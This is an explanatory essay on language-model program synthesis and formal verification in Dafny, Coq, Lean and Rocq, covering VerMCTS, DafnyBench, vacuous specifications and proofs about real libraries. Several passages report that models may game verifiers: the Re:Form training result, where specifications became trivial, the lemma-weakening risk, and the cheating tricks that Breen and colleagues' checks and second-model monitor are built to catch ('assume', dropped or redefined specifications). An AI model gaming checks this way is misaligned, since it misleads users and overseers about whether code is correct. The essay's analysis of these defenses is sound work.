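The search now selects the widen node and has the model generate another continuation from the earlier point. This can help it recover from code that is valid but useless. One task is to write an optimizer and prove that it removes every unnecessary addition. An optimizer that misses some of them is still valid Dafny, so it passes. The proof is then impossible, so the search has to go back and generate a different optimizer.

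How soon the search abandons the failing program depends on the prior. The earlier version of the paper used a prior of 0.2, which would raise the widen node's second score to 1.04, so this would happen sooner.

### What the 2024 experiments found

For the later version, Brandfonbrener and colleagues wrote nine problems in Dafny and six in Coq. Besides the arithmetic optimizer, the problems include inserting a number into a search tree and reversing a list. Another requires a proof that moving forward five business days from a weekday leads to the same day of the week. A program counted as a solution only if it also passed a check lemma that the model had not seen.

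The language model was an open model with 34 billion parameters, based on Meta's Code Llama. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared VerMCTS with three other methods, including repeated sampling, in which the model writes whole programs until one passes. Each method could generate up to 5,000 tokens per attempt. On average, VerMCTS's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of repeated sampling. Four of the 15 problems were not solved by any method.

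The earlier version measured time instead of tokens and used 13 prompts, some of them variants of the same problem. These are a few of its results:

| Task | Tree searches that succeeded within 10 minutes | Whole programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial, Dafny | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Optimizer keeps the value, Dafny | 5 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
| Optimizer removes every addition of 0, Dafny | 1 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
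| Search tree, Dafny | 4 of 10 | 2 of 100 |
| List that repeats an element, Coq | 8 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
| Factorial, Coq, no hints | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because a search takes minutes and a single sample takes about a minute or less. Time per solution is a fairer measure. On the search tree task, sampling took about 70 minutes per solution, while ten searches of at most ten minutes each found four solutions, or at most 25 minutes per solution. On the factorial task in Dafny, sampling took only 106 seconds per solution, so tree search had little to improve on.

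Some of the Coq results also depended on detailed hints. The search never proved the arithmetic optimizer correct without hints, but it succeeded in five of ten attempts with hints that spell out the proof almost line by line. Every method received the same hints, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but the results are weaker evidence that the model could have found the proof itself.

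Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried to make the search more reliable. In one variant, whenever a Coq proof got stuck, the search turned the remaining goal into a separate lemma and tried to prove that first, with help from an automatic prover. Without the hints, this raised successes on the optimizer from none to nine of ten. In another variant, they trained the model further on nine corrections to its Dafny syntax, taken from an unrelated problem. Successes in Dafny rose from five to ten of ten on the optimizer but fell from four to none on the search tree.

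### What stronger models have changed

The same experiments included a stronger competitor, ChatGPT4. It solved 3 of the 13 prompts when it wrote whole programs without help, and 6 with a plugin that ran the verifier and returned the error messages. When it also received the problem one step at a time, it solved 10. This was similar to the tree search, which found at least one solution for 11.

VerMCTS uses only the verifier's score and discards the error messages. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe their search as "blind" and "still somewhat brute force". ChatGPT4 could use error messages to repair its mistakes, and a coding agent, a language model that runs tools by itself, does the same. When a model can do this, going back to an earlier point and trying again at random is often wasteful. The four unsolved problems therefore show the limits of a much weaker model restricted to 5,000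 tokens, and are little evidence of what language models can do in 2026.

Egolf and Tripakis accept this change and make a narrower case for search. They regard the leading companies' models as particularly good at writing code and do not try to compete with them. But these models are expensive, run on other people's computers and are closed to outside inspection, and their owners could withdraw them. A small model that runs locally has none of these drawbacks, but on its own it still fails at most such tasks. Their results suggest that search can make up for much of the difference between small and leading models when each task is a single function with a logical specification. There appears to be no published test of VerMCTS with a leading model of 2026, so it is unclear how much its tree search would still add.

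Stronger models have not removed the need for the verifier. Egolf and Tripakis expect that as people generate more code they cannot trust on sight, they will want more checking after it is written, and therefore more logical specifications.

### Did VerMCTS grow out of miniKanren?

Byrd and Amin co-authored both VerMCTS and *Multi-stage Relational Programming*. Both methods check a program before it is complete and discard it if it cannot succeed. Amin (2025) demonstrated Dafny, multi-stage miniKanren and VerMCTS in a single talk, *Metaprogramming, Synthesis, and Verification*, at a conference in Brisbane.

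Relational synthesis continued after the work with language models began. The staging paper appeared in 2025, after VerMCTS. The reference list of VerMCTS contains no work on miniKanren, not even the 2018 paper on neural guidance that Byrd co-wrote. The papers therefore do not support the conclusion that the language model simply took over from the relational search.

VerMCTS takes its selection rule from research on game-playing programs, and it discusses several earlier uses of tree search with language models. A short summary of the project's code repository, published on the website Best of AI, names one of these, *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2023), as the inspiration. The summary is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the paper's reference list.

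Brandfonbrener and colleagues also contrast their method, which writes programs from left to right, with earlier work that scores programs with holes. As a result, VerMCTS usually can't reject a function until it is finished, and the verifier's result then shows only whether the function was accepted. A relational interpreter can reject a function that still has holes. The evidence suggests that these are two parallel lines of work by some of the same people, with a common idea about when to give up on a program.

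## What does a passed check tell us about generated code?

One of the problems that Brandfonbrener and colleagues set for VerMCTS is a function `repeat(x, n)`, which should return a list of n copies of x. There are three separate grounds for trusting such a program:

| Ground for trust | For `repeat` | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The code passes some tests | `repeat(7, 3)` returns (7 7 7) | Relational interpreters, including the one in Barliman |
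| The code provably meets a specification | For every x and n, the list has length n | Dafny and Coq, and methods that use them, such as VerMCTS |
| The specification says what the user wants | The user also wanted every element to be x | A person, perhaps with tools that help to test the specification |

A proof covers all inputs, but only for the property that someone wrote down, so a test can still catch an error that the proof allows. For example, a function that always returns n zeros meets the length specification for every input but fails the one test in the table. A missing property in Dafny can let an error go unnoticed, just as a missing test in Barliman did with a wrong `append`.

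Amin has argued in print that people should concentrate on specifications. In the introduction to VerMCTS, she and her co-authors propose that the language model write the specifications and proofs as well as the code. "The LLM contributes fruitful suggestions and the verifier ensures soundness", they write, so users can focus more on the specifications and less on the rest. In *dafny-annotator*, Poesia, Loughridge and Amin (2024) make the stronger claim that, leaving speed aside, verified software can only have errors in its specification. If the model drafts the specification too, someone still has to check that it is the right one.

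### A lemma the model never sees

The prompt for `repeat` asks for the function and a lemma (a statement with its proof) called `repeat_correct`. The lemma should establish that the list has length n and that every element is x. Since the model writes both the statement and the proof, it can prove something easier, such as the length alone, and the verifier will accept it.

To catch this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues add a second lemma to the finished program before they verify it. In Dafny it looks like this:

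```
lemma CHECK_repeat_correct(x: int, n: nat)
  ensures |repeat(x, n)| == n
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> repeat(x, n)[i] == x
{
  repeat_correct(x, n);
}
```

Each `ensures` line states a property that Dafny must prove. The vertical bars mean length, and `[i]` is the element at index i, counting from 0. The last line calls the model's lemma, which lets Dafny use whatever the model proved. If the model proved only the length property, the call doesn't help prove the second one. Verification then fails unless Dafny proves the second property by itself, in which case the property is true anyway. Verification also fails if the model proved its lemma only for a special case such as x = 0, because the check lemma has to hold for every x.

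A person had to write this lemma, which required knowing that both properties mattered and how to express them in logic. The user of a real system would have to do the same.

The protection also varies from task to task. In the task where an optimizer must remove every addition of 0, the check lemma requires `optimal(optimize(e))` for every expression e. But the model defines `optimal`, so if it defined every expression as optimal, an optimizer that removes nothing would pass. The lemma for `repeat` is harder to satisfy this way because it uses length and indexing, which are part of Dafny and can't be redefined by the model.

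### Automating the proof

Two projects that Amin co-wrote in 2024 start from code that already has a specification. Proofs are expensive to write by hand. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved it correct in Coq, and its proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Dafny automates much of this work but still needs hints. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate them with a method that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to a limit. A slightly simplified version looks like this:

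```
method AddUpTo(limit: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == limit * (limit + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < limit
    invariant k <= limit
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The `invariant` lines are hints, and Dafny also checks that each one is true when the loop starts and after every pass. When the loop ends, `k` equals `limit`, so the second invariant becomes the required result.

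DafnyBench, a benchmark by Chloe Loughridge, Amin and others, has 782 programs with such hints removed. A model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program, without changing the specification. The best success rate in 2024 was 68%. In 2026 Breen and colleagues reached 92.7%, or 725 programs, with a system that returns Dafny's error messages to the model and lets it try again. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis whose author helped re-run the benchmark, also reports that newer models did much better than in 2024.

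Most of that improvement seems to come from repairing failed attempts. GPT-5.5 verified 54.6% of the programs on the first attempt, barely more than the 53.8% that *ATLAS* (2025) reports for Claude 3 Opus, the best model when the benchmark appeared. With error messages and repeated attempts, GPT-5.5 reached 88.9%. Differences of a few points between systems are less meaningful. For example, about four points of the 86.2% in *DafnyPro* (2026) come from fixing 70 of the benchmark's own programs.

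The other project, dafny-annotator, adds the hints. A language model takes the program as input and generates several hints, without having to specify where they belong. The tool tries each one everywhere the syntax allows and keeps the first that Dafny accepts. It repeats this until Dafny can prove the whole method or the tool runs out of attempts. A bad hint does little harm, since hints do not affect what the program computes.

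Poesia and colleagues removed the hints from 326 programs that they had kept out of the training data. Dafny could still verify most of these, so they tested the tool on the other 83. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it succeeded on 13, or 15.7%. There was little Dafny code to train on, so they spent $10 having GPT-4o invent ideas for programs, write them, add hints and propose changes, while Dafny filtered the results. This produced 699 programs, of which Dafny fully verified only 46. After training on these 699 programs and on DafnyBench, the small model succeeded on 42 of the 83, or 50.6%. When trained on all the available DafnyBench programs alone, it had still succeeded on 13.

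Even a perfect score on either task would leave open whether the specifications were right, because both tasks supply them.

### Verified programs that prove very little

When a model has to write the specification as well as the program, the share of programs that the verifier accepts can be almost meaningless. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, using an existing method that relies on Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the programs returned the right result.

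Only 1.9% had an `ensures` line that referred to a separately written specification. That figure understates quality, since a programmer can also write a good property directly in the line. Vempaty and colleagues object to treating the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness. They don't blame the method, because its prompt contains no such properties.

Their own system requires a reference to the specification, yet on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. A verified program can fail because its specification is too weak. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for (5 3 7) then passes.

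Training can make this worse. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model only for specifications that Dafny accepted. Acceptance rose, but the quality of the specifications kept falling, and some became trivial. Adding another reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered acceptance.

Even a careful specification may omit something that users take for granted. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny, with specifications that they checked against the original problems. Their system produced verified solutions for 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. They then converted the verified solutions to Python and ran the contest's tests. Of 75 easy solutions, 32 passed, as did 6 of 52 medium ones. All the failures came from using too much time or memory, not from wrong answers. The proofs showed that the solutions met their specifications,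 but the specifications did not require speed. The conversion to Python also caused part of the slowness.

### Proofs about software in daily use

Some properties need little debate, such as that a library should not crash. Researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem made use of this in October 2026. They reported in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

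These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The researchers turned the expected outcome into a specification that requires the program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and in the process Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

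EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits:

- The guarantee covers 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and does not show that the libraries have no other bugs.
- It assumes a model of the machine, in which a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory runs on Linux and a RISC-V processor.
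- Claude could not prove the property for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications without proofs.

If Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the new code and doesn't protect anyone still running the old version. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, but it has invited others to verify them independently.

A library that returns wrong answers without crashing would satisfy this specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such mistakes break a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The company's researchers tried four ways of finding these mistakes with language models, and the simplest worked best.

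Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google attempted a more demanding specification in *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026). They proved security properties of the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol, including that its initial exchange of keys stays secret. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean, a proof language similar to Coq, accepted these only if they matched the approved specification. Readers still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which is a lot to review even though it is 250 times less than the proofs.

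### Has the difficulty only moved?

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again. He would therefore take AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reply that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models of the environment. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in expertise in these areas staying valuable, but the Rust results of Vempaty and colleagues support their claim about specifications.

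Code that passes a check can also fail because of bugs in the software it runs on. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified implementation of zlib, a compression library, and found a buffer overflow (a write past the end of allotted memory). The bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a proof is a claim about every possible input, so one mistake in a definition, a machine model or the prover can invalidate the whole claim. Proofs about compiled code reduce this risk because they do not depend on the compiler, but Keles thinks the remaining assumptions are still very large.

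One response is to test the specification itself. *VERINA* (2025) runs model-written specifications against test cases. One specification required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list, when it could also be equal, and a test with equal values exposed the mistake. Vempaty and colleagues describe a similar method that also uses answers known to be wrong. A specification that accepts one of them is too weak. For the list (5 3 7), the wrong answer 0 would expose the faulty specification for the largest number. Tests can therefore help even when there is a proof, though they cover only the cases someone thought to test.

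Keles proposes that anyone who calls software "formally verified" should say which properties were proved and what the proof assumes. This would make a weak specification easier to notice, though it wouldn't improve the specification itself.

In her current projects, Amin aims to bring specifications closer to ordinary programming. Her Harvard project list includes Dafny Sketcher, listed under generating and verifying programs and proofs, and LemmaScript, a set of verification tools for TypeScript, a language widely used for web applications. LemmaScript relies on Dafny and Lean for checking. Researchr's *Nada Amin* page lists a 2027 workshop paper on LemmaScript whose title includes the term "agent-first", which suggests that its main users are meant to be coding agents.

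At the same workshop, Amin and others are due to present *Djinnlang: Higher-Level Programming by Unambiguous Specification with an LLM in the Compiler*. The title suggests that the programmer writes a precise specification rather than code, and that a language model in the compiler helps turn the specification into code. That would take her 2024 position to its conclusion, since the specification would become the program that people read and edit. Mistakes in the specification would also matter more.

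Amin also has a commercial interest in this approach through Midspiral, the company she co-founded.

Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so it is not a purely technical question. A better language can make a specification precise and easy to read, but it can't determine which dose limit a hospital should specify.

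### Correct code and a well-behaved model

A proof is about a program, not the model that wrote it. Breen and colleagues assume that their model may cheat. Before Dafny runs, their system rejects any file that drops part of the original specification or uses a command such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. A second language model then looks for subtler tricks, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true. If the first model tries all of these tricks and then submits a solution that uses none of them, the program is correct, but that is no reason to trust the model with other work. An agent could write a verified function and then delete the wrong files.

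Brandfonbrener and colleagues claim soundness only for the generated programs. Breen and colleagues warn that verified code can create misplaced confidence when its specification is incomplete or does not match what the user intended. Anthropic argues for verification on security grounds, saying that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defenses are no longer enough. This argument does not depend on whether Claude itself behaves well.
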